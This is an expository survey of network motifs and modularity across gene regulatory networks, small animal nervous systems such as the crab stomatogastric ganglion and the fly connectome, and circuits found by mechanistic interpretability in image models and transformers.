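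Two feed-forward loops can join in 12 ways. In the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast, two of these account for 80 to 90 per cent of the pairs. In one, the loops share only X, and in the other they share X and Y but have different targets. In the worm's nervous system, 58 per cent of pairs belong to two other types, in which one neuron receives input from most or all of the others.

When loops share X and Y, we can work out the cluster's behaviour from that of a single loop. If each target has an AND gate and its own threshold, and Y has a half-life of 30 minutes, targets with thresholds at 10, 50 and 90 per cent of Y's steady level switch on after 5, 30 and 100 minutes. The cluster turns genes on in order of their thresholds, provided that the load on Y is small. *Topological Generalizations of network motifs* had already found that bacteria and yeast extend the loop only by adding targets.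 But duplicating the gene for Z also adds a target, so the prevalence of these clusters doesn't show that selection favoured the timing.

Other combinations behave in ways that their parts do not. Singh and colleagues call a statistically significant combination of motifs a *hypermotif*, whether the motifs share a node or an edge connects them. They describe work by Adler and Medzhitov (2022) on feed-forward loops in which one gene also regulates itself. When the loop is incoherent and the self-regulating gene is Y, the repressor, Z produces the usual pulse if X starts high, but rises late and stays high if X starts low. Presumably Y has two stable levels, and the starting level of X determines which one it reaches.

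Singh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the gene in the role of Y often regulates itself in *E. coli*. But under Thomas's rule, two stable states require a positive feedback loop, and Shen-Orr and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of self-regulating transcription factors in *E. coli* repress themselves. Unless the self-regulating Y genes differ from this pattern, the explanation covers only a minority of them.

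A motif can also gain a behaviour when it is connected to another motif. In a model of one neural hypermotif, two three-neuron circuits share an edge and oscillate in step, but one of the circuits alone, with the same parameters, falls silent. In another hypermotif, three genes that steer immune cells all repress one another, forming three mutually repressing pairs. Three separate pairs would have eight joint states, but these pairs share genes, and the network directs cells into three types, each with a different gene dominant.

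Researchers can derive all of these behaviours once they know the rules, so hypermotifs do not rule out composition, but they do make it more work. A catalogue of single motifs is no longer enough, and a catalogue of pairs helps only if adding a third motif does not change the behaviour again.

### One wiring pattern, two behaviours

In a hypermotif, each motif still has its own place in the network. Jiménez and colleagues (2017) searched for simulated networks that could do two jobs, and found that the jobs often did not occupy separate parts of the network. Jaeger and Monk describe these jobs as *lateral induction* and *lateral inhibition*. In lateral induction, a cell switches its neighbours into its own state, and the change spreads across the tissue as a wave. In lateral inhibition, a cell prevents its neighbours from adopting its state, which leaves a pattern of evenly spaced cells.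 A signal from the tissue determines which job the network does.

Most of the networks fell between two extremes, which Jiménez and colleagues called *hybrid* and *emergent*. In a hybrid network, each job used its own genes and connections. In an emergent network, both jobs used exactly the same ones, so a researcher looking for the part responsible for each job would find the same part for both.

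*Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network* (Verd, Monk and Jaeger, 2019) examines a natural network close to the emergent extreme. Four *gap genes*, *hunchback* (*hb*), *Krüppel* (*Kr*), *knirps* (*kni*) and *giant* (*gt*), help lay out the segments of the fruit-fly embryo. Each is active in broad bands between head and tail, and they repress one another. Proteins from the mother, including Bicoid and Caudal, form gradients along the embryo, so the genes receive different inputs at different positions. The edges of the bands stay in place in the front part of the trunk but move forwards over time further back.

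Verd and colleagues used a model that other work had already fitted to measured protein levels. In each nucleus, the concentration g of a gap protein follows

dg/dt = Rφ(u) − λg

Here R is the maximal rate of production, λ is the rate of loss, and φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The input u is a constant plus a weighted sum of the gap and maternal proteins, where negative weights represent repression. The model leaves out diffusion between nuclei, which earlier studies had found inessential. Its 164 equations therefore separate into 41 independent systems of four.

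The team removed one gene at a time from the model at the start of the last stage before the embryo folds, and checked whether the others still behaved correctly. In most positions, the model could do without one of the four genes.

| Distance from head end | Dispensable gene | Remaining genes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *kni* | *hb*, *Kr*, *gt* | Several stable states; edges stay in place |
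| 49–59% | *gt* | *hb*, *Kr*, *kni* | Edges stay in place in front of 52%, and move behind it |
| 61–75% | *hb* | *Kr*, *kni*, *gt* | Damped oscillation; edges move forwards |

After the team pared each trio down to its essential interactions, all three had the same wiring, known as an AC/DC circuit. It combines a ring of three repressions, which can oscillate, with mutual repression between two of the genes, which can act as a switch. Connection strengths and maternal inputs determine which behaviour appears. The middle trio shows both behaviours with the same connection strengths, depending on its position in the embryo. The circuit also occurs in the developing spinal cord of vertebrates, where, according to Jaeger and Monk, it acts as a switch.

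This is a clear failure of constancy, but composition does better. Verd and colleagues simulated each trio alone, with realistic maternal inputs, and each reproduced most of the full model's behaviour in its own region. But the rear trio stopped matching the full model beyond 63 per cent, perhaps because a fourth trio also acts there.

Even where the protein levels matched, the mechanisms sometimes differed. Behind the 52 per cent boundary, the full model spirals in towards a steady state. The middle trio follows nearly the same curved path, but for most of that time its steady state is of a kind that does not produce spirals. Its path curves because the steady state moves as the maternal inputs change.

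The division into trios also helped to explain a difference between species. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, the moving edges extend much further forward, to about 40 per cent. This fly probably has a more extensive Bicoid gradient, which in the fruit-fly model should push the boundary backwards. Strengthening *Kr*'s repression of *hb* moves the boundary forwards instead, and there is independent evidence that this repression is stronger in the scuttle fly. Moving the boundary as far as 40 per cent also requires a change in the front trio, which takes at least one more altered connection. Verd and colleagues could not test this account directly, because the available model of the scuttle fly was not good enough.

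### Dividing the dynamics instead of the graph

Jaeger and Monk turned this approach into a general proposal. They define a *dynamical module* as a distinguishable activity of a system that stays qualitatively the same over some range of contexts. A researcher first divides the whole system's behaviour into activities, then asks which components produce each one. Different activities may share all their components. Switching and damped oscillation are two dynamical modules of the gap-gene network, though no division of the network diagram into parts separates them.

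For networks of on/off genes, Irons and Monk had developed an algorithm to find such modules. It compares the network's *attractors*, the steady states or repeating cycles in which the network can end up, and looks for smaller patterns that occur in several of them. For example, ten separate pairs of mutually repressing genes have 1,024 joint steady states, but 20 patterns, two for each pair, are enough to describe them all. Here the patterns match the wiring, but the method does not require them to.

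Irons applied it to a model of the yeast cell cycle, which has a single attractor and at first looks indivisible. The cycle has six checkpoints, where a cell waits until it has finished a task such as repairing its DNA. Blocking the checkpoint regulators in the model produces additional steady states. Irons compared these states and identified 13 smaller patterns. Several genes always behaved alike, so Irons could reduce the model to seven core components and then to four, which still produced a qualitatively equivalent cycle.

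No comparable algorithm exists for models with continuous concentrations. Jaeger and Monk acknowledge that researchers using these models can't be sure that they have found every activity, or that a finer division isn't possible. Dynamical modules can simplify a model and explain its behaviour, but researchers must first have a working model of the whole system. Motifs were attractive partly because they might spare researchers from building one.

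It is also unclear how independent a dynamical module has to be. In vertebrate embryos, body segments form with the help of a clock in each cell and signals that synchronise neighbouring clocks. Blocking the signals can change the speed of the clocks. Jaeger and Monk still count the clocks and the signalling as separate modules, because researchers can tell their activities apart. This standard is less strict than Simon's, which requires weak interactions between subsystems.

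### When the graph does divide the dynamics

Kadelka, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity of biological systems*, proved that, under certain conditions, dividing the graph also divides the dynamics. They studied on/off networks in which all nodes update at once. They defined a module as a group of nodes that can all reach one another by following directed edges, and to which no more nodes can be added without losing this property. Every feedback loop therefore lies within a single module, and all edges between any two modules run in the same direction.

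The theorem gives a procedure for finding all the attractors of the whole network. One first finds the attractors of the upstream module, then feeds each one into the downstream module as an input and finds the downstream module's attractors under that input. Each resulting pair is an attractor of the whole network, and there are no others.

In one example from Kadelka and colleagues, two genes copy each other's state, so the pair can stay at 00, stay at 11, or alternate between 01 and 10. Two unconnected pairs have ten joint attractors, one for each of the nine combinations and one more because two alternating pairs can be in step or out of step. Kadelka and colleagues then connected the pairs so that one gene in the second pair can switch on only if a gene in the first is also on, which reduces the total to six. If the first pair is at 00, the second must end at 00. If the first is at 11,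 the second keeps all three of its attractors. If the first alternates, the second either stays at 00 or alternates in step with it.

The downstream pair therefore does not keep the behaviour it has in isolation. Researchers can still use the theorem to work out the network's behaviour from its modules, because it specifies exactly how to recalculate each module for each input. This can save a lot of work. A network of 60 genes has about 10^18 states, but if it consists of six modules of ten genes, each module has only 1,024 states to search for a given constant input.

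Kadelka and colleagues applied the idea to a published model of pancreatic cancer with 69 nodes and three modules of more than one node. They looked for the smallest set of nodes that would force the cancer cell to self-destruct. Working through the modules in order, they found that controlling one node in the first and two in the second was enough, and a search of the whole network gave the same three nodes. They warn that working module by module occasionally yields a larger set than necessary.

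The theorem's usefulness depends on how much feedback a network has. Of 122 published models of gene regulation, nine had no module of more than one node, 83 had exactly one, and 30 had several. For the 83, the theorem separates the central module from the nodes that only feed into or out of it, but does not divide the module itself. Larger models tended to have more modules, and Kadelka and colleagues suggest that many modellers had deliberately studied a single function. The gap genes are linked by feedback and form one module, which the theorem cannot divide, so it does not conflict with the findings of Verd and colleagues.

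These modules also don't correspond to motifs. A feed-forward loop has no feedback, so it counts as three modules of one gene each. The theorem describes only a network's attractors, which the loop's delay does not affect. Updating all genes at once can also create cycles that Thomas considered unrealistic. If the genes in the example change one at a time, the alternating states disappear, and the connected pairs have three attractors instead of six. Other researchers have used a similar division to find the attractors of networks that update this way.

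The condition that edges between modules run in only one direction is harder to meet in a cell than in a diagram. Load alone need not violate it, because researchers can include the binding sites when they study the upstream module, provided the number of sites is fixed. Competition for ribosomes does violate it, because every active gene leaves fewer ribosomes for all the others. If a diagram included an edge for each of these effects, the active genes of a cell would merge into one module. Leaving those edges out is an approximation of the kind Simon described, and it is more accurate when the competition is weaker.

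## 2004–2025: Small circuits in animal nervous systems

Diagrams of nervous systems also leave out influences that change what a circuit does. Neurobiologists have studied the effects of these influences most closely in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 27 neurons that moves a crab's stomach. They know how these neurons connect, can identify each one from animal to animal, and can record its activity.

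The ganglion produces two rhythms. The *pyloric* rhythm runs continuously at about one cycle per second. The *gastric mill* rhythm, which drives chewing, is about ten times slower and comes and goes. In the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. A pacemaker fires first and inhibits two followers, called LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, the followers rebound and fire bursts. LP recovers before PY, partly because the pacemaker inhibits LP mainly through a fast synapse and PY mainly through a slow one. LP also inhibits the pacemaker, and LP and PY inhibit each other.

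### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied how precisely such a circuit must be tuned. They used one model cell for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. The pacemaker and LP cells each had five versions and the PY cell had six, which differed in their ion channels, the proteins that let current through a cell's membrane. Four of the seven synapses could each have one of five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could each have one of six. The team simulated all 20,250,000 circuits that result from the 150 combinations of cells and 135,000 combinations of strengths.

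In about 4.05 million circuits, or 20 per cent, the three cells burst in the right order. For a stricter test, the team measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages.

These successful circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the circuits and is also weak in real animals. The team then picked one successful circuit with a medium-length cycle and kept only those within 10 per cent of it on every feature. That left 633 circuits, in which most of the synapses still varied over the full range.

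A synapse of strength 0 is a missing connection, so some of the successful circuits had different wiring diagrams. Conversely, circuits with identical synapses but different cells could behave very differently. In one, LP fired continuously while the other two cells were silent, and in another, PY burst only once every two cycles. Payne and Wagner's enumeration of gene circuits gave a similar many-to-many relation between wiring and function, but the circuits here were compared with a rhythm recorded in animals.

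The parameters still matter, since nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed the stricter test. A synapse can have almost any strength, but only if the other parameters have suitable values. The team had chosen model cells that already behaved like isolated stomatogastric neurons, so the share of successes would probably be lower among arbitrary cells. They acknowledge that a real circuit has to work under many chemical conditions, which might rule out some of the 452,516 circuits that passed.

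Later models show a similar spread. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of circuits with the same order of bursts and similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters span more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* uses 100 different models with similar outputs and finds that the rhythm tolerates changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own conductances. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a wiring diagram, which shows the synapses but not the conductances.

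### Mutual inhibition as a clock

Mutual inhibition, which can store a bit in a pair of genes, can instead generate a rhythm in a pair of neurons. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* describes how researchers built a mutually inhibiting pair from living crab neurons. They isolated two gastric mill neurons and connected them through a computer, which read each cell's voltage, calculated the current an inhibitory synapse would produce, and injected it into the other cell. They also added a current that switches on when a cell is inhibited and pushes its voltage back up. In such a pair, one neuron fires while the other is silent, until the silent one recovers and takes over.

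The two inhibitory edges form a positive loop. A lasting oscillation needs a negative loop, which is inside each neuron, where a fall in voltage switches on the current that reverses it. A wiring diagram with two nodes and two edges doesn't show that loop. Changing either the synapses or the added current can alter the period several-fold, so even a diagram with synapse strengths would not be enough to predict the rhythm.

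### Three ways to change rhythm

Many stomatogastric neurons can switch between the pyloric and gastric mill rhythms. Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder (2013), in *Multiple Mechanisms Switch an Electrically Coupled, Synaptically Inhibited Neuron*, modelled this switching with five cells. One pair of cells inhibit each other and alternate quickly, and a second pair do the same slowly. The fifth cell, the hub, has an electrical synapse with one cell in each pair and receives inhibition from the other cell in that pair.

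The hub can start out firing in time with the slow pair, then switch to the fast pair if the experimenter weakens the inhibition onto the hub, the electrical synapses, or the mutual inhibition within the pairs. Someone who recorded only the neurons' firing would see much the same switch in all three cases and could not tell which connections had changed.

Later simulations of the same circuit varied the hub cell. The modellers found 143 versions of it that oscillated within about 2 per cent of the same frequency in isolation but had very different conductances. With strong inhibition onto the hub and weak electrical synapses, nearly all 143 gave the same pattern in the full circuit. With weak inhibition and strong electrical synapses, some hubs joined the slow pair, others joined the fast pair, and in a few circuits all five cells fired at one frequency. The hub's frequency in isolation was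 therefore enough to predict the circuit's pattern only in the first setting, and studying the hub alone cannot show which setting it is in.

A circuit may also have more than one stable rhythm with the same parameters, much as the gene pair has two stable states. *Key Bifurcations of Bursting Polyrhythms in 3-Cell Central Pattern Generators* found this in several arrangements of three connected neurons.

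### What neuromodulators change

In a living animal, chemicals called *neuromodulators* do much of this retuning. They include dopamine, serotonin and many small proteins called neuropeptides, and their effects on how neurons and synapses respond can last for seconds, minutes or even hours. A modulator can silence a synapse, strengthen one that had no detectable effect, or make a neuron that fires steadily fire in bursts. Every neuron and synapse in the stomatogastric ganglion can be modulated. Modulators can also drift to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them, so even a perfect map of the synapses would not show where they act.

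The crab neuron LPG, for example, normally takes part only in the pyloric rhythm. When another neuron, MCN5, is active, LPG bursts in both the pyloric and chewing rhythms, and a neuropeptide that MCN5 releases reproduces part of this effect. Different inputs can also produce similar rhythms. Rodriguez, Blitz and Nusbaum (2013), in *Convergent Rhythm Generation from Divergent Cellular Mechanisms*, studied a chewing rhythm that experimenters can trigger by stimulating the neuron MCN1 or by applying a certain neuropeptide. The two versions are alike, but the cells generate them by different mechanisms.

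The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their connections since the mid-1980s. One pair of sensory neurons, ADL, detects a chemical signal from other worms. Their chemical synapses drive the worm away from the signal, while their electrical synapses with a hub neuron promote gathering. A neuropeptide receptor can quieten the hub, which suppresses gathering but leaves the chemical synapses working. The map therefore contains circuits for two opposite responses to the same signal, so predicting the worm's behaviour also requires knowing its chemical state.

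Modellers could add each modulator to the circuit diagram as another node. This may work well for a circuit with one or two important modulators, but the worm has more than 100 neuropeptides.

### Removing transistors one at a time

Researchers can still learn a lot about such circuits by ablation. To find out how the worm avoids a light touch, experimenters killed neurons with a laser and watched which responses disappeared. The touch neurons in the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes, PVC, is essential for the response. PVC has just two electrical and two chemical synapses with the touch neurons, so a researcher who followed the most numerous connections would have missed it.

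Nobody has a complete account of the worm that would show what such experiments miss. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscience methods to a machine whose design is fully known. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers and games consoles. They treated starting up each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as a "behaviour" of the chip.

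Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases, all three games still loaded, and in 1,560 cases none did. The remaining 385 transistors were each necessary for one or two of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that a program may or may not need, though a naive experimenter might conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording thought the pattern was unlikely to hold for other games.

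Their other methods also found structure that said little about how the chip works:

- An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into types. Some of the groups did match real jobs, such as storing a bit, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them directly controlled brightness.
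- Activity averaged over regions of the chip contained rhythms like those in brain recordings. In the chip they were by-products of the computation.
- A test of whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another correctly found that the registers, small stores for data, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
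- A method that summarised all the transistors' activity as a few signals recovered the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but not its organisation into parts such as adders and registers.

The chip is a composed system in Levins's sense. Engineers built it from gates, adders and registers, so a correct decomposition exists, and the results are hard to dismiss by saying that the chip was too tangled to decompose. A failure to find modules with these methods is therefore weak evidence that a system has none.

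The main reply is that brains may not be organised like chips. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise it. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) highlights the premise that the brain works like a supercomputer, which it attributes to the large brain-mapping consortia. Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ greatly. Brains are noisier, far more parallel and more redundant, and they can reorganise after damage. But most of these differences make a brain harder to analyse, so they give little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

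The choice of behaviour is a more serious limitation, which Jonas and Kording raise themselves. Starting a game uses much of the chip. If the chip had only repeated one arithmetic operation, the ablations might have identified the adder. The worm experiments had the advantage of testing a narrow behaviour, backing away from a touch. AI researchers who ablate units in a model also have to choose which task to test.

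### When a steady state survives

The chip's wiring did allow its behaviour to be simulated exactly, because every transistor follows the same known rule. A similar assumption lets mathematicians prove what happens when they embed a small network of model neurons in a larger one. *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks* (2018), by Carina Curto, Katherine Morrison and colleagues, deals with neurons whose firing rates x follow

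dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + [θ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ]₊

Here θ is a constant drive, the same for every neuron, and the brackets set negative totals to zero. Every neuron inhibits every other. The weight Wᵢⱼ is −1 + ε if the diagram has an edge from j to i, and −1 − δ if it doesn't, so an edge means weaker inhibition. Both ε and δ are positive, and ε is less than δ/(1 + δ).

A *fixed point* is a set of firing rates at which a network stays if it starts exactly there. Suppose a small network has a fixed point at which all its neurons are active, and we add other neurons that start out silent. Silent neurons send no signals, so the original neurons receive the same input as before. The fixed point survives unless an added neuron receives a total input above zero, which would make it start to fire. We can check each added neuron separately and ignore its connections back to the original network.

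The check becomes a matter of counting if every neuron in the small network receives the same number of edges, d, from the others in it. This property is called *uniform in-degree*. If there are n neurons, they all fire at the same rate:

x = θ / [n + (n − 1)δ − d(ε + δ)]

An added neuron that receives k edges from the small network has a total input of

θ − x[n(1 + δ) − k(ε + δ)]

Substituting for x shows that this is zero or less exactly when (k − d)(ε + δ) ≤ δ. Since ε is positive and k and d are whole numbers, the condition reduces to k ≤ d. The fixed point survives if no added neuron receives more edges from the small network than that network's own neurons do.

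Three neurons in a one-way cycle (1 → 2 → 3 → 1) each receive one edge, so n = 3 and d = 1. With ε = 0.25, δ = 0.5 and θ = 1, each neuron fires at a rate of 1/3.25, or about 0.31, at the fixed point. Whether the fixed point survives when we add a fourth neuron depends only on how many edges that neuron receives from the cycle.

| Edges from the cycle to neuron 4 | Total input to neuron 4 | Fixed point of the cycle |
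|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.38 | survives |
| 1 | −0.15 | survives |
| 2 | +0.08 | disappears |
| 3 | +0.31 | disappears |

The cycle's fixed point is unstable. After a small disturbance, the rates spiral away from it and each of the three neurons in turn becomes the most active. Adding a fourth neuron that receives at most one edge does not remove this instability. The rhythm may still change, because neuron 4's input varies during the rhythm and the rule depends only on that input's value at the fixed point.

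This is constancy over a range, as Wimsatt recommended, and the limits of the range are known exactly. The rule is this precise only because all the neurons receive the same drive and connections have only two possible strengths. If connections can have any strength, we can still test whether each added neuron's input is positive, but counting edges is no longer enough. Stomatogastric neurons, which have their own channels and modulators, fit these assumptions even less well.

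### What a fly's wiring predicts

By 2024, neuroscientists had a wiring diagram for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts the two- and three-node motifs among its roughly 130,000 neurons, compares them with those of other animals, and examines the strength and neurotransmitters of the connections in each motif. A neurotransmitter usually indicates whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so this analysis includes some information that the early, unsigned counts lacked.

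About 30 per cent of the neurons belong to a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that are also densely linked to one another. Dense links among so many neurons will produce many three-node patterns. Some motifs may therefore be common because of this core, regardless of their local function.

Other researchers used the wiring to predict activity without looking for motifs. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) describes a model of 64 types of neuron in the pathways that detect motion. The modellers took the connections from the wiring diagram. The properties of individual neurons and synapses were unknown, so they used machine learning to find values that let the network detect motion in videos. The model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although they had not fitted it to recordings. However, they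 had to know what the circuit was for, which is often unclear in other parts of a brain.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how far wiring constrains neural activity in general. They simulated a "teacher" network, standing for a real brain, and trained a "student" with the same connections but unknown neuron properties to reproduce what the teacher did. When the student was trained only to match the teacher's performance on a task, its internal activity was often quite different. Training it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons was often enough for it to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons too. The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contained, rather than on the total number of neurons.

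Two neurons are enough to see why a recording can help so much. Suppose each inhibits the other through a synapse of known strength 1, but we do not know how strongly they respond, g₁ and g₂. Small departures from their steady rates follow

- dx₁/dt = −x₁ − g₁x₂
- dx₂/dt = −x₂ − g₂x₁

These departures change at rates of −1 ± √(g₁g₂). They die away if g₁g₂ is less than 1 and grow if it is greater, so we cannot tell from the wiring alone which will happen. From a recording of neuron 1 after a disturbance, we can work out g₁g₂ and therefore the time course of neuron 2's response, but not its size.

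More recent work suggests that the answer also depends on which aspect of activity one wants to predict. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) models a fly larva's nervous system. It attributes the overall size and shape of the response to the number and weights of each neuron's connections, and the routing of particular inputs to the exact wiring. Milo and colleagues' randomised networks keep each node's number of connections but scramble its partners. If the larval result holds more widely, an excess of motifs relative to these randomised networks may matter little for a nervous system's overall response, and more for where a given signal goes.

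## 2020–2026: Recurring circuits in artificial neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a large advantage over those who study flies, because they can read every connection strength exactly, run the network on any input and change any part of it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that this access makes it practical to study such networks neuron by neuron, much as biologists study cells. The team, then at the AI company OpenAI, worked mostly on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Researchers now call this kind of work *mechanistic interpretability*.

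### Three claims and a borrowed word

*Zoom In* makes three claims, which it calls speculative:

- *Features* are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle. It corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and often to a single neuron.
- Weights connect features into *circuits*, which researchers can understand in detail.
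- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. This claim is known as *universality*.

Universality involves both recurrence and some constancy, because two features count as similar only if they respond to the same thing. Olah and colleagues hoped that circuits would compose, so that with enough effort researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about its circuits.

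Their best-studied example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation. The weights show that the network builds each unit from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. At each point along the curve, these excite the unit if they have a similar orientation and inhibit it if they have the opposite one. When the team rotated a photograph that excited one detector, that detector gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family started.

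Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then built a small network with weights set by hand according to this account. Its curve units responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Unlike an ablation, this experiment shows that the understood weights are enough to produce the behaviour, at least for synthetic curves. The natural detectors also have many smaller weights that nobody has explained, and Olah and colleagues could not rule out that some rare image without a curve would excite these detectors.

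The team kept finding the same abstract patterns in InceptionV1 and other models, and called them "circuit motifs", a term from systems biology. One of these motifs is *equivariance*, in which a layer contains several transformed copies of the same feature and the weights that build them are transformed to match. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) count ten rotated copies of the curve detector, and also describe copies that differ in size, colour or left–right direction.

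Another motif is the *union over cases*. InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for those that face right. Over three layers, the pathways inhibit each other, and then both excite a unit that responds to a dog's head facing either way. Suppose the left pathway starts at 0.6 and the right at 0.4, and each layer doubles a pathway's value and subtracts the other's previous value, with negative results set to zero. The values become 0.8 and 0.2, then 1.4 and 0. Mutual inhibition, which allowed a pair of genes to store a memory and a pair of neurons to produce a rhythm, here increases the difference between the two pathways.

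### Motifs without a count

The word "motif" took on a different meaning when AI researchers borrowed it from biology. Olah and colleagues found their motifs by inspection, without comparing them with randomised networks. They also defined them partly by what the units respond to, so the pattern of connections alone is not enough to identify, for example, a union over cases.

The standard comparison would not have worked anyway. When every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, Milo and colleagues' procedure can't swap any edges because the new edges would already exist. Two such layers of ten units contain 45 × 45 = 2,025 bi-fans, as does every network with the same degrees. A useful null model would have to scramble the weights or use untrained networks.

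Without one, it is hard to say how surprising these motifs are. Photographs contain edges and curves at every angle, so rotated copies of a detector may reflect the photographs more than any property of neural networks. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues did test a prediction, by training a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts of several families from InceptionV1, including curve detectors. The rotation was built in, so the informative result is that the same kinds of feature appeared. However, the network was very poor at classifying images.

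The evidence for universality was also limited in 2020. Four well-known image models all contained curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, which often mark the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether such simple features were typical or exceptional.

### Inside a transformer

Language models use a different design, the *transformer*, which splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to divide a transformer's calculations into parts.

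For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream, does a calculation and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's stream into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

*Attention heads* move information from one token's stream to another's. A head computes a *query* for the current token and a *key* for that token and each earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more the head *attends* to that token, meaning the more it copies from it. A separate set of weights determines what it copies. *MLP layers* (short for "multilayer perceptron") consist of ordinary artificial units and process each token's stream separately. They hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

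Every layer adds to the same stream, so a head can directly affect any later head. The strength of this effect depends on whether the later head reads the directions that the earlier one writes to. Elhage and colleagues calculated this strength from the weights and subtracted the amount expected for random matrices of the same shape. This gave them a chance baseline for the strength of single connections, but not for the number of times a pattern recurs.

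### Completing "A B … A"

Elhage and colleagues began with toy transformers that had one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. With one layer, a head can learn only fixed associations, such as raising the probability of "mind" after "keep … in". Where the head attends and what it copies are determined separately, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team found many such errors in the weights. In this case, knowing how a part works makes it possible to predict what the whole model does, including its mistakes.

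Two-layer models developed a more flexible circuit that repeats earlier sequences. Given the text "A B C A", where each letter stands for a token, the circuit predicts B as the next token.

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at B now records that the token is B and that A came before it.
2. In the second layer, an *induction head* computes a query at the final A that matches any position whose preceding token was A. The key at B matches.
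3. The induction head therefore attends to B, copies it to the final position and raises the logit for B.

The circuit is named after its second head, the induction head, but it needs both heads. Ablating only the induction head and concluding that it performs the whole task would be the mistake Wimsatt warned about with his electronic oscillator.

This rule works whatever A and B are. To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model the same random sequence of tokens three times in a row, so knowledge of language could not help. The induction heads still attended to the right places.

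How well the circuit works depends on the rest of the text. A head's attention to a token is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the tokens the head can attend to, where s is the match between query and key. If the right token scores 5 and the others score 0, the head gives it 98 per cent of its attention in a text of four tokens, but only 13 per cent in a text of 1,000. The right token would need a score of about 10.8 to get 98 per cent in the longer text. If A has occurred twice, followed once by B and once by D, and both match equally well, the head splits its attention equally between B and D.

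### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce most *in-context learning* in large transformers, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much lower the model's average error, or *loss*, is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

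Olsson et al. (2022) trained models of many sizes and found that in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, appears abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. This difference rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stays there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads form in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form them, show no such jump.

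Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training but may have a common cause, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) also reports two interventions. In the first, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head's key could include the previous token without help from another head. One-layer models then learned from context too, and larger models did so earlier in training. In the second, they ablated heads one at a time in small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

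Their own assessment separates two claims, and the evidence for both weakens as models grow.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

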